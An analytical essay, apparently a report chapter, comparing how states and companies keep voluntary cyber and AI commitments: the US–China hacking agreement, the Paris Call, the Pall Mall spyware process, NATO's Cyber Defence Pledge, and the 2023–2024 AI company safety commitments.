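The decline in Chinese hacking matches the timing of American pressure better than that of the promise. The indictment came just as the decline was starting, and the threat of sanctions came just before the further drop in 2015. FireEye's Kevin Mandia counted that threat among the causes, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. If pressure was the main cause, it probably led China both to cut back its hacking and to make the agreement.

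Changes within China fit the evidence nearly as well. Xi had been fighting corruption in the army since early 2013, and in January 2015 investigators were looking into 16 senior officers. Some commercial hacking may have been a private business. The 2014 indictment describes an officer of Unit 61398 whose work for a state-owned company included building a "secret" database of information about the steel industry. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern, less corrupt army. He thought China as a whole lost little by giving up this hacking, although individual companies and army units lost a great deal.

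The army's reorganisation is a weaker explanation for the start of the decline. China created its Strategic Support Force, which brought military hackers under central control, on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline had happened. Some tightening of control may have come earlier, since Xi took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014.

Hackers may also have become harder to catch. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute suggested that they had moved from "vacuum cleaner" spying, in which they took everything and sorted it later, to selected targets. This would have made intrusions fewer and less visible. It probably explains some of the decline but not most of it. The heads of the NSA and the CIA, whose agencies have their own sources, also said in 2016 that they were seeing less hacking from China. FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline.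 In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, which its executives blamed on the downturn in Chinese activity.

Other hackers changed targets. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye followed one group that stopped attacking American organisations and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. The group still used servers in the United States, presumably to attack organisations elsewhere. The agreement would allow some of this hacking, since stealing Russian military secrets for the Chinese army gives no company an advantage.

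### One company's customers

FireEye could see only part of the hacking. Its 3,100 customers in 67 countries included more than half of the 500 largest American companies, according to Weedon (2015), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The sample was large but not random. Small suppliers and foreign subsidiaries may be easier to steal from and less likely to hire a security company. Oren Falkowitz, a former NSA analyst who ran a competing firm, thought the sample was too small to show whether hacking had risen or fallen.

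The national security blog emptywheel pointed out another problem. Companies may call in FireEye months or years after a break-in, so the latest totals could rise as investigators discover older intrusions. This affects the figures for 2016 much more than those for 2014, so the date when the decline began is more reliable than the low level it reached.

FireEye's totals also include intrusions into public bodies and do not separate commercial theft from other spying. They therefore measure Chinese hacking in general, while the agreement forbids only commercial theft.

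### Security companies as monitors

Governments used this work anyway. A senior American official told Reuters that the administration would consider the report when monitoring the agreement, although it was not ready to declare that China was fully complying.

Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, argues that companies can make up for the lack of inspectors. Hackers who attack many victims reuse tools, servers and people, so a company with many customers can recognise them. Porter thinks companies may also have kept a few ambiguous incidents from dominating American politics by documenting the overall decline. He worked for FireEye, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. In theory, public evidence that a rival is keeping its word is as useful as evidence of cheating, because it gives the other side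 a reason to withhold penalties.

The purpose of an intrusion is much harder to monitor than the identity of the intruder. FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Three of them entered the networks of four semiconductor firms, but FireEye saw no data leave. Another group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Navigation software has both military and civilian uses, so calling this a breach of the agreement would require knowing who in China received the files, which a security company usually cannot observe.

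Porter accepts that companies should inform governments and leave enforcement to them. FireEye's study covered only Chinese groups, so it provided no evidence on whether the United States kept its side of the agreement.

### Accusations of breach from 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that Chinese hacking for business information was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* lists this among several findings about Chinese practices, and President Trump responded to the findings with plans for tariffs. The legal test was harm to trade, so the hacking finding was not in itself a ruling that China had broken the 2015 agreement.

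That accusation came in December, when the United States charged two members of a Chinese hacking group known as APT10. In the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quoted the 2015 promise and said that the alleged hacking violated it. SecurityWeek quoted a similar statement by Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, who cited China's promises to Britain and to the G20. Governments have almost never been this specific when alleging violations of the UN norms.

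Rosenstein also mentioned three recent cases involving a branch of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. The officers charged in 2014 were from the army. Army hackers may have withdrawn from commercial theft while the ministry continued it or took it over, which would fit the idea that Xi was mainly disciplining the army. But prosecutions cover only the hackers investigators caught, and FireEye's count ends in May 2016, so we can't determine from either source how far the hacking recovered.

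The FireEye analyst in The Cipher Brief warned in 2017 that China had kept its hackers and could return to its old level whenever it liked. He also expected a trade dispute to make American companies more attractive targets, and one had begun by 2018. Sanctions deter a government only if it expects to avoid them by behaving well, and tariffs imposed over a long list of other complaints gave China less reason to expect that. But some of the hacking came before the tariffs, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

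### How the agreement differed from the UN norms

In the White House document that announced the agreement, the two governments also welcomed the UN experts' report, so they endorsed both sets of promises on the same day. Unlike the UN norms, which apply to every state and cover many kinds of conduct, the bilateral agreement named one practice, and the victim did not have to persuade other countries to care about it.

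The victim was also a country that China could not easily ignore. Security companies made it more likely that the United States would detect a breach and identify the hackers, and Obama's sanctions order made a response more believable. This raised all three probabilities in the earlier calculation of when a breach is worthwhile. China could also hope to avoid the penalty.

Commercial theft is easier to track than sabotage or hidden access like Volt Typhoon's, because it involves many intrusions over many years, enough for a company to plot a trend.

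China's leaders also seem to have had their own reasons to rein in the army's hackers, so the leaders had less to gain from breaking the agreement. This may have mattered more than anything in the text, and it is the hardest condition for the drafters of another agreement to copy.

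## The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace

President Macron launched the Paris Call on 12 November 2018 during the first Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation whose organisers now act as the Call's secretariat. The Call has almost none of the features that helped the US–China agreement. It has more than 1,200 supporters instead of two, its nine principles cover most of cyber security, and nobody has threatened to punish supporters who ignore them.

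States, local governments, companies, universities and charities can join the Paris Call. A year after the launch, Jordan explained in *Europa Calling* that an organisation only had to email the French foreign ministry to join. The founding text contains no entry test, no duty to report and no procedure for expelling a supporter.

### Nine aims and no direct promise of restraint

Supporters affirm their willingness to work together towards nine aims, which the table summarises from the French Foreign Ministry's text.

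| Principle | Shared aim | Kind of pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People and infrastructure | Prevent and recover from cyber activity that seriously harms individuals or critical infrastructure | Action, with restraint implied |
| 2. The internet | Prevent deliberate and substantial damage to the internet's "public core", such as the system that matches web addresses to machines | Action, with restraint implied |
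| 3. Elections | Strengthen the capacity to prevent foreign hacking that aims to undermine elections | Action |
| 4. Intellectual property | Prevent the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage | Action, with restraint implied |
| 5. Non-proliferation | Develop ways to stop malicious tools from spreading | Action |
| 6. Product security | Make digital products more secure throughout their life and supply chain | Action |
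| 7. Cyber hygiene | Support good basic security for everyone | Action |
| 8. No private hack-back | Take steps to stop companies and others from hacking their attackers in return | Action for governments, implied restraint for companies |
| 9. Norms | Promote international norms and confidence-building measures | Action |

None of the nine aims includes a promise by supporters to refrain from anything themselves. A government that attacked a foreign hospital would clearly be working against the first aim, and a company that broke into its attacker's network would be working against the eighth. But every supporter endorses the same list, even though a bank can do little to protect the internet's core and most charities employ no hackers, so it is often unclear who should do what.

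On paper, the Call goes further than the UN norms in two places. Hebrew University's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2019) points out that the first principle omits norm f's condition about international law. The Call also states that the law of armed conflict applies to cyberspace, a point that had helped cause the UN talks to fail a year earlier. France could include this because it did not need Russia or China to agree.

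By contrast, the principle on trade secrets turned the G20's 2015 promise into a shared aim of preventing their theft. Nicola Bonucci, a former general counsel of the OECD, praised this focus on prevention in Paris Call Working Group 4's *Advancing International Cyber Norms*. He concluded that supporters should look to technical solutions more than legal ones, which would make the principle mostly advice to potential victims.

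### Who joined and who stayed out

The Call gained supporters quickly at first, but few after early 2021. The Council of Europe counted more than 50 states and 130 companies and groups around the launch. A year later, Microsoft's *Paris Call* (2019) reported 74 states and over 600 private bodies. Lété's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* (2021) gives 79 states and 688 companies for February 2021. The official site, Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace*, listed 81 states and 706 companies in April 2025.

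The most important late supporter was the United States, which joined with the European Union in November 2021, after all EU member states had signed. The State Department's spokesman said in *The United States Supports the Paris Call* (Price, 2021) that the decision "does not mark a change in U.S. Government policy". He described the Call's language as broad and said the United States would interpret it in line with its existing commitments.

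Russia and China have not signed the Paris Call. India had not signed as of 2021, and Iran and Israel had not signed as of early 2019. Some companies from these countries signed anyway, including Huawei from China and Kaspersky from Russia, so a company's signature is weak evidence of its government's intentions.

These absences make the conduct of signatories hard to interpret. The states blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts, Volt Typhoon and the attack on Albania never endorsed the Call, so they had made no promise under it. Supporters such as Norway and Japan carry out far fewer destructive attacks than Russia does, but this was just as true before the Call began in 2018. Von Stein's problem with the IMF treaty is more extreme here, since joining the Call required almost nothing of states and those with the most to give up mostly stayed out.

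Signing the Paris Call does not show that a government has renounced offensive hacking. The United States had reportedly placed code in Russia's power grid before it joined, and it announced no change afterwards.

### What the working groups produced

In November 2020 the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, announced six working groups to put the principles into practice. They started in March 2021 and presented results that November.

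The fifth working group had the task most relevant to whether these commitments work. It set out to build an index of "cyberstability", a measure of how safely people can use cyberspace and how peacefully states settle disputes about it, but it produced only a method and left the index for others to build. Paris Call Working Group 5's *Building a Cyberstability Index* (2022) explains that the data behind existing indices was often not public, so nobody could check it. The group warned that without open data, outsiders could not tell which agreements had helped reduce tension between countries. It also doubted the reliability of information that organisations volunteer about themselves.

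Microsoft, the security company F-Secure and the University of Florence led the fourth group, which wrote recommendations on all nine principles. Participants complained that cyber norms were "fuzzy" and that companies running critical infrastructure often did not know them. The group suggested that states might consider peer reviews, in which neighbours would rate each other's compliance. These reviews would have been a modest form of verification, but the group listed them last, as an option to explore.

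The third group wanted companies and civil society to have a larger role in the UN talks. According to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call*, the group's report drew on more than 80 participants and made seven recommendations, including an inclusive process for admitting outside groups. The group also hoped that states would create a permanent UN body. They did so in 2025, but France and other governments had been pressing for one since before the group met. A single state can still veto an outside group's admission to that body, so the third group didn't get the inclusive process it wanted.

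Kaspersky and Cigref, an association of large French companies and public administrations, led the sixth group, which produced tools for supply chain security, according to Zawya. Such tools may make a company that uses them harder to hack, but a list of tools doesn't show that anyone used them.

### Projects that supporters would have run anyway

The Paris Call site also lists individual supporters' projects under each principle. Many of these projects are useful, but the Call did not cause them, because they were already under way or part of a supporter's ordinary business. The European Emergency Number Association set up its cyber security group after the WannaCry attacks of 2017, a year before the Call. The French company YesWeHack offered its bug bounties, which reward people who report software flaws, as a contribution to non-proliferation.

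The Call's most plausible effect is a series of workshops on election interference that Canada, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy held throughout 2020. They organised the series around the Call's third principle and turned the results into a guide to good practice. The Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit, also linked its work to the Call. Jordan, who worked there, reports that people in 180 countries had consulted its guide to stopping forged email. She also describes outreach for its election security toolkit but does not say how many election offices adopted it.

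Such projects can usefully change system administrators' daily work, but that is quite different from changing whom a government decides to hack.

### Spyware bought by signatories

The fifth principle, on stopping malicious tools from spreading, is a fairer test than most because several governments that endorsed it were also customers of the spyware industry. The industry's best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO. *Cyber Mercenaries Decoded* (Rice, 2024) describes how Pegasus breaks into phones through flaws unknown to their makers, often without the owner doing anything. The operator can then read messages, switch on the microphone and track the phone's location. NSO sells it for fighting terrorism and organised crime, but journalists and civil society groups have shown that clients also used it against opposition politicians, activists and reporters.

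The World Economic Forum (2018) listed all EU members, Mexico and Morocco among the Paris Call's first supporters. In November 2021 a senior politician in Hungary's governing party confirmed that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus spyware, and two months later the leader of Poland's governing party acknowledged that Poland had it too. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed that someone had infected the phones of Mexican journalists and a human rights defender with Pegasus between 2019 and 2021, after Mexico had joined the Call.

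In 2021 a consortium of journalists found Macron's phone number on a list of possible Pegasus targets. Le Monde reported that a Moroccan security service had selected it, which Morocco denied. A number on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. But if the report was right, Morocco, one of the Call's first supporters, had considered spying on the Call's founder.

It is hard to say that any of these governments broke the fifth principle, because the Call does not define "malicious" tools or mention intelligence gathering, as the Hebrew University article noted early on. A government can argue that a tool it licenses for its police is not malicious. Still, governments that promise to help stop these tools from spreading and then pay for them are working against their own aim. The market is large. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries.

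The Call had no procedure for dealing with any of this. Months before the revelations about Macron's phone, Lété had warned that nobody monitored compliance and that no mechanism existed to press supporters to observe the principles. The fourth working group's chapter on non-proliferation, published later that year, mainly covers how to get people to report software flaws responsibly. It suggests a social responsibility index for companies that sell cyber tools, but names no spyware company and no government that bought from one. The number of state supporters kept rising slowly, so there is no sign that anyone was made to leave.

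In 2023, supporters responded collectively by forming a working group on "cyber mercenaries", companies that sell hacking tools and services. The group published agreed recommendations that November in the Paris Peace Forum's *Taming the Cyber Mercenary Market* (2023). The Forum also raised the subject at the UN, where its *Joint Stakeholder Letter Cyber Mercenaries* urged states not to weaken references to the problem. Supporters addressed the spyware market as a whole but took no action against the customers among them.

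### The Pall Mall Process

In February 2024, three months after those recommendations, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London to deal with the same market. The Paris Peace Forum's *The Pall Mall Process Enters a Decisive Phase* (2025) traces it to the Call's working group. The organisers have an interest in saying so, but the two governments also say, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom* (2025), that the process "builds on the work started by the Paris Call".

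The Call was probably one influence among several. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Multistakeholder commitments from the Paris Call community* notes that the 2023 recommendations built on principles the Accord's members had released that spring. France and Britain could also have started the process without the Call, though it gave them a group of people who had already discussed the problem and agreed on some answers.

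The Pall Mall texts are more specific than the fifth principle. In April 2025, 21 governments backed a code of practice for states, which 27 have now signed. It contains commitments on how they handle the trade. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) offers the code's supporters help with controlling exports. In November 2026, 14 governments adopted a second set of guidelines, for companies. Under these guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk.

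The guidelines are also voluntary. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that they contain no penalties and rely on governments to put pressure on companies, as customers and as the authorities that approve exports. This pressure could work, because a spyware company that loses its government customers has few others. But some of those governments are part of the problem. Italy endorsed the guidelines, and in 2025 an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the country's intelligence services had used another spyware product, Graphite, on activists who rescue migrants at sea. Participants have also complained that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries.

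Campaigners had asked for more, including a mandatory "kill switch" that would let a seller disable its product. In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) argues for binding rules. For now, it is hard to tell whether the voluntary rules make a difference. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, said that countries were taking steps at home but there was no clear way to track them (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

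Spyware victims have seen little benefit so far. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that victims in Europe still face years of litigation and get few answers because governments cite national security. Pall Mall is the Call's most substantial legacy, but there is not yet good evidence that it has led any government to buy less spyware or use it more carefully.

### The organisers' stocktaking and the defence of a forum

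In June 2022, nearly four years after the launch, the organisers met supporters in Lille to assess the Call's impact. The Paris Peace Forum's account, *Paris Call Meeting at the International Cybersecurity Forum* (2022), gives the number of supporters but reports no case in which a supporter had changed its conduct. The organisers were still asking how to "achieve actual implementation" of the nine principles.

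By 2024 the Call had narrowed to two long-term objectives, limiting the spread of commercial hacking tools and protecting the internet's public core. In April 2025 the top notice on its official site was still the one from November 2021 welcoming the United States and the EU. The Forum has meanwhile taken up AI and published a report on it in 2025. Macron's November 2026 declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is separate and has its own signatories.

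Defenders can reply that restraint is the wrong standard for judging the Call. Lété recognized its weaknesses but thought it was the best available place for governments, companies and civil society to work on cyber norms together. He doubted that enforcement would succeed, for technical and political reasons, and thought the Call was better suited to developing ideas and helping people put norms into practice. The path from the 2023 working group to Pall Mall suggests that it sometimes did this.

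Describing the Call as a forum is a reasonable defence of its existence, but it gives up the larger claims made for it. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that the signatures demonstrated a widespread consensus about acceptable behaviour, and the official site says that supporters commit to adopting responsible behaviour. If the Call is a forum, the figure of 81 states is closer to a measure of participation than of consensus or commitment.

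The Paris Call could also have done more to check compliance. Lété proposed a central office that might eventually monitor it, and the working groups suggested peer reviews and open data. The Paris Peace Forum's current description of the initiative, *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, mentions none of these. The Call would probably have had fewer supporters if it had adopted them. Pall Mall's code for states is more demanding and has a third as many signatories.

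## NATO's Cyber Defence Pledge

NATO's leaders adopted the Cyber Defence Pledge at their Warsaw summit in July 2016, more than two years before the Paris Call. Unlike the Call, the pledge has a yearly check on whether members are doing what they promised. It is also easier for governments to support, because keeping it mostly means protecting their own networks and doesn't restrict what they can do to others.

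According to Rolland's *North Atlantic Cyber Defense*, an account from the French foreign ministry, France had argued for the pledge well before the summit. In 2014 the allies had agreed that a large cyber attack could trigger Article 5, the collective defence clause of their treaty. The pledge added the matching duty from Article 3, which requires each member to maintain its own ability to resist attack. Rolland explains that it made sense to start with defence because attackers can hide who they are and keep each operation just below the level of an armed attack. The best response for now is therefore to leave them less to attack. Better defences work even against unidentified hackers, so allies can keep this pledge without attributing attacks.

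### Seven commitments among allies

In NATO's published text, the leaders promise to develop the "fullest range of capabilities" for defending national networks and infrastructure, and to fund and staff this work adequately. They also promise to increase contact between national cyber defence bodies, share information about threats, improve skills among everyone involved in defence, and train and exercise their forces. The seventh commitment is to speed up their earlier cyber defence commitments, which suggests that some were running late.

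The pledge does not say how much allies should spend on cyber defence. In *NATO*, Shea (2017), then a senior official of the alliance, links it to a 2014 pledge to spend at least 2 percent of GDP on defence. He thought the cyber pledge committed allies to put some of that extra money into cyber defence, but he acknowledged that it set no minimum. The cyber pledge does not mention the 2 percent target, and each government can decide what "adequate" means.

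A promise by governments to protect their own networks can be useful because some of the benefit goes to allies whose networks are connected to theirs, and governments tend to spend too little on things that mostly help their neighbours. NATO owns few military assets and relies on those of its members, so one badly defended ministry can endanger a joint operation.

Shea adds that more capable allies may not want to share sensitive information with a country whose defences are below a minimum level. A country that falls behind may therefore lose intelligence even if nobody sets out to punish it. Restraint pledges lack this advantage, because a state that secretly breaks one loses nothing until somebody catches it.

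### How the assessment works

Each government first assesses itself in seven areas: strategy, organisation, processes, threat intelligence, partnerships, capabilities and investment. It grades itself on a four-level scale, from relative beginner to advanced.

Governments fill in the survey at meetings between NATO headquarters and the national authority that handles cyber security (Besch 2018, *Protecting European networks*). That authority is often a civilian body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, so NATO had to get used to working with agencies outside the defence and foreign ministries. The survey focuses on capabilities, such as whether a member can monitor a network around the clock, or detect an attack and trace it.

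NATO's staff then use the answers to look for gaps and report to defence ministers. The first report was due in June 2017. The findings can also inform NATO's regular defence planning, which sets capability targets for each member, so a weakness found in the survey could become a target for that country.

NATO cannot fine a member or take it to court for falling behind. Shea expected peer pressure to get members to keep up, because governments that could see each other's results would want to meet their targets and stronger allies would offer to help weaker ones.

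One weakness is that governments assess their own abilities, which they have reason to exaggerate if they fear embarrassment or understate if they want assistance. The Record reported that Albania's prime minister complained at the 2023 summit, a year after the Iranian attack on his country, that the US Congress was not providing enough money for cyber defence. Still, a national official who has to answer NATO's questions in person will find it harder to mislead the alliance than one who only submits a form.

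The measurements also took a long time to become useful. The pledge called for an assessment on "agreed metrics", but a year later Shea was still hoping that the first answers would help NATO's staff develop more precise ones. In a speech published by NATO (2021), the deputy secretary general called for clearer and more measurable resilience targets, including for cyber. In 2024, the deputy secretary general said that a revised questionnaire offered a quantifiable measure of allies' cyber defences "for the first time ever". Even NATO's own staff therefore have only rough self-assessments of where members stood in the pledge's early years.

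### What secrecy allows and prevents

NATO has a good reason not to publish the results. A list of the countries that cannot monitor their networks at night would be very useful to Russian intelligence. Besch found in 2018 that allies were unwilling to tell even each other how vulnerable and how well prepared they were. By 2024, according to a speech by NATO's deputy secretary general, they had supplied "detailed, line by line information" about their capabilities and gaps. If that is accurate, they had become much more candid, and they would be unlikely to give such answers if NATO published them.

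But secrecy also limits the pressure. A bad score may embarrass a defence minister in front of colleagues from other governments, but voters never find out, and opposition politicians cannot quote it in a budget debate. Researchers also cannot check whether countries improved faster after 2016 than before, or whether those that graded themselves "advanced" were better at stopping intruders.

NATO could reduce this drawback without helping attackers much by publishing how many allies are at each level without naming them. The counts would show whether the alliance as a whole was improving, but confirming that each government had graded itself honestly would require someone else to test its networks.

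### Whether the pledge changed what allies did

At the first conference on the pledge, in Paris in May 2018, NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said that almost every ally had upgraded its cyber defences in less than two years "as a result" of the pledge. In the speech, which NATO published, he cited France, which was investing 1.6 billion euros and employing thousands more experts.

France is poor evidence that the pledge had an effect. Rolland reports that France had been strengthening its cyber defences since a 2008 defence policy paper, and that it then promoted the pledge. In Downs and colleagues' terms, France had chosen an agreement that required little change from what it was already doing. The pledge may have done more for countries that followed France's lead, but Stoltenberg did not name one.

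Later speeches were no more precise. At the 2019 conference, Stoltenberg said in *Remarks* (2019) that allies had improved their capabilities and legal frameworks and had devoted more people and money to cyber threats, but he gave no figures. The deputy secretary general said much the same in 2021, citing as examples a new German law on IT security and more than $1.6 billion for critical IT infrastructure and cyber security in the American recovery plan. But the deputy also described how hackers had recently used SolarWinds software to get into a huge number of companies and government agencies. That attack gave the United States reason enough to spend more, even without a NATO pledge.

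Besch, too, could not tell how much of the new spending was due to the pledge and how much to the attacks, and spending is a poor measure in any case. Computer hardware and software are cheap compared with fighter jets, while training people is expensive, and there is no simple formula for how much cyber defence a country needs. NATO usually justifies its equipment targets by pointing to what Russia has. That works for tanks, but Portugal cannot work out how many network analysts to hire from the size of Russia's hacking force.

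The meetings with national authorities are more promising evidence. Besch reports that the real shortcomings found there were often in staff training and education, which a comparison of budgets could easily have missed. NATO also used the meetings to share good ways of recruiting and keeping experts, particularly in cyber forensics. Helping governments learn from each other is a modest effect, but the pledge could plausibly have caused it, since it was the reason for the meetings. NATO could do less about the shortage of experts. Demand far exceeded supply, and the best people could go to private companies if governments didn't offer competitive pay and modern technology.

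In 2024 NATO's deputy secretary general praised the Netherlands for its progress on government traineeships, cyber reserves and retraining. This suggests that at least one member was working on the right problem, though he did not say whether the Dutch got any of these ideas from the pledge meetings.

### The 2023 revision

The allies strengthened the pledge at their Vilnius summit in July 2023. Christian-Marc Lifländer, who headed NATO's section for cyber and hybrid policy, told The Record that it was no longer something "just delegated to allies to implement". For the first time it included national goals, which he described as "almost minimum requirements". NATO classified the goals. The revision also added a maturity model, a path for each ally from its current level to the one it should reach.

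The goals introduced in 2023 made the pledge more demanding, at least within NATO. A government could previously call almost any budget adequate, but now its allies can point to a goal that it accepted and has not met. Outsiders cannot tell whether the goals are ambitious, and a goal that nearly everyone had already met would change very little.

In 2024, 18 partner nations from outside the alliance attended the pledge conference for the first time as a group, and NATO says partners use the questionnaire to track their own defences. They have not made the pledge and face no pressure from ministers to improve their scores, so they presumably find the questionnaire useful as a checklist. Some of its value to allies may likewise have little to do with the pledge.

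The next conference took place in May 2025 at the Polish Cyber Command. According to NATO (2025), participants discussed progress in protecting critical infrastructure, particularly energy, transport, communications and water. They also agreed they needed to exchange more information, which the allies had promised to do nine years earlier.

Seven months later, hackers attacked energy sites in Poland, the host country. They got into one heating plant through insecure network settings that were common there, so basic weaknesses had evidently survived in one of the sectors the conference had singled out. A break-in does not prove that a government neglected an action pledge, because good defences sometimes fail.

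Officials have continued work on the pledge, but NATO's leaders have given it less attention. In January 2026, military response teams from 14 nations practised in Luxembourg against simulated attacks, in an exercise that U.S. European Command's *NSPA hosts military Cybersecurity Exercise ‘Cyber Unity 2026’* (2026) describes as supporting the pledge. NATO's *The Secretary General’s Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the pledge one sentence, and NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, which the leaders issued in July 2026, does not mention it.

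### The 2 percent target and the EU's directives

Two other commitments from the same period are useful comparisons. The allies' promise to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence was also voluntary, but anyone could check whether they kept it. The EU's directive on the security of network and information systems, adopted in the same month as the pledge, was binding law.

| | Cyber Defence Pledge | 2 percent target | EU directive of 2016 |
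|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | No | Yes |
| What others can check | Self-reported capabilities | Defence spending as a share of GDP | Whether countries have passed the required laws |
| Who sees the results | NATO and its members | Everyone | Everyone |
| Pressure to comply | Peer pressure | Peer and public pressure | Legal enforcement |
| Early result | "Almost every" ally had upgraded by 2018, according to NATO | Six allies met it in 2017 | 11 countries met the May 2018 deadline |

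Publicity did not produce quick results. Only six allies met the 2 percent target three years after it was set, according to the Kosciuszko Institute's *2018 NATO Summit in Cyber Context* (2018). In 2023 more than half still expected to miss it, including France, Germany and Italy. The European allies and Canada had raised their combined spending every year since 2014, but for nearly a decade most of them remained below 2 percent. Spending then rose steeply, and NATO's annual report says that every ally met the target in 2025, excluding Iceland, which has no armed forces. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and American complaints about low European spending probably explain most of this rise. The published figures at least let critics identify the allies that were below the target.

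A spending target also has a weakness, because a country can spend 2 percent of its GDP badly. The cyber pledge is at least meant to measure what members can do. The Atlantic Council's *Supersize Cyber* (2020) proposed combining the two approaches by adding a 0.2 percent target for cyber spending to the existing pledge. Outsiders could then have checked spending while NATO continued to assess the results in private.

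At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core defence. Up to 1.5 percent can go to other purposes, including defending networks, protecting critical infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. Cyber defence has no share of its own, so a government could reach 1.5 percent while spending very little on networks. The allies will review the plan in 2029. Unless they publish a breakdown by then, it will be hard to tell from the new target whether they are keeping the cyber pledge.

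The EU's directive went further by setting minimum standards for the organisations that run critical infrastructure and requiring them to report significant attacks to specialised national teams. This addresses a problem that NATO has trouble with. Besch points out that a company whose power plant suddenly shut down would probably not call NATO first, even if the consequences for defence were severe.

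Binding law was slow as well. Only 11 of the EU's 28 members had written the directive into national law by the deadline. But the EU could identify the others and take legal action against them, and in 2022 it replaced the directive with a stricter one that covers more sectors. The EU's record on the UN norms was also best where it had binding law and regulators to enforce that law.

The directives also make the pledge's effect harder to isolate, because most NATO members are in the EU and had to improve their defences anyway. Researchers could compare these members with the six EU countries that were outside NATO in 2016, such as Austria and Ireland, which were subject to the same directive but had not made the pledge. That group is small, and two of the six, Finland and Sweden, have since joined NATO. A large difference might still show up, but researchers would need comparable data on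 both groups, and NATO keeps its members' results secret.

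## AI company commitments of 2023 and 2024

AI companies have mostly judged for themselves whether they are keeping their safety commitments, much as NATO members assess their own cyber defences. The first joint commitments date from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

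In May 2024, 16 organisations made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Companies have found the promise to hold back models much harder to keep than the promise to publish frameworks.

### Eight commitments to the White House

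The table sorts the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Commitment | What companies promised | Kind of pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to look for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking or self-copying | Action, some reporting |
| 2. Information sharing | Join a forum and exchange information on risks with companies and governments | Reporting and action |
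| 3. Model security | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and insiders | Action |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find problems | Action |
| 5. Labelling | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images | Action |
| 6. Public reports | Publish what new models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests | Reporting |
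| 7. Research | Study societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Action |
| 8. Public benefit | Build frontier AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Action |

None of the eight commitments is a promise to refrain from something. The document's introduction says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release, but no commitment specifies what a company should do with a model that fails its tests. The eighth commitment is to build and release AI, which the companies already planned to do.

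The July version was also narrow in scope. Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. A company catching up with OpenAI could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

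Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### The Seoul promise to hold back a model

Nine of the 16 initial signatories in Seoul had already made the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI and six organisations outside the United States: Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

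The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the White House list as "current best practices" and adds a procedure for severe risks. The companies agree to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. If they cannot keep risks below the thresholds, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

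That sentence is a restraint pledge, and a strong one if the thresholds are strict. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not who would make the assessment.

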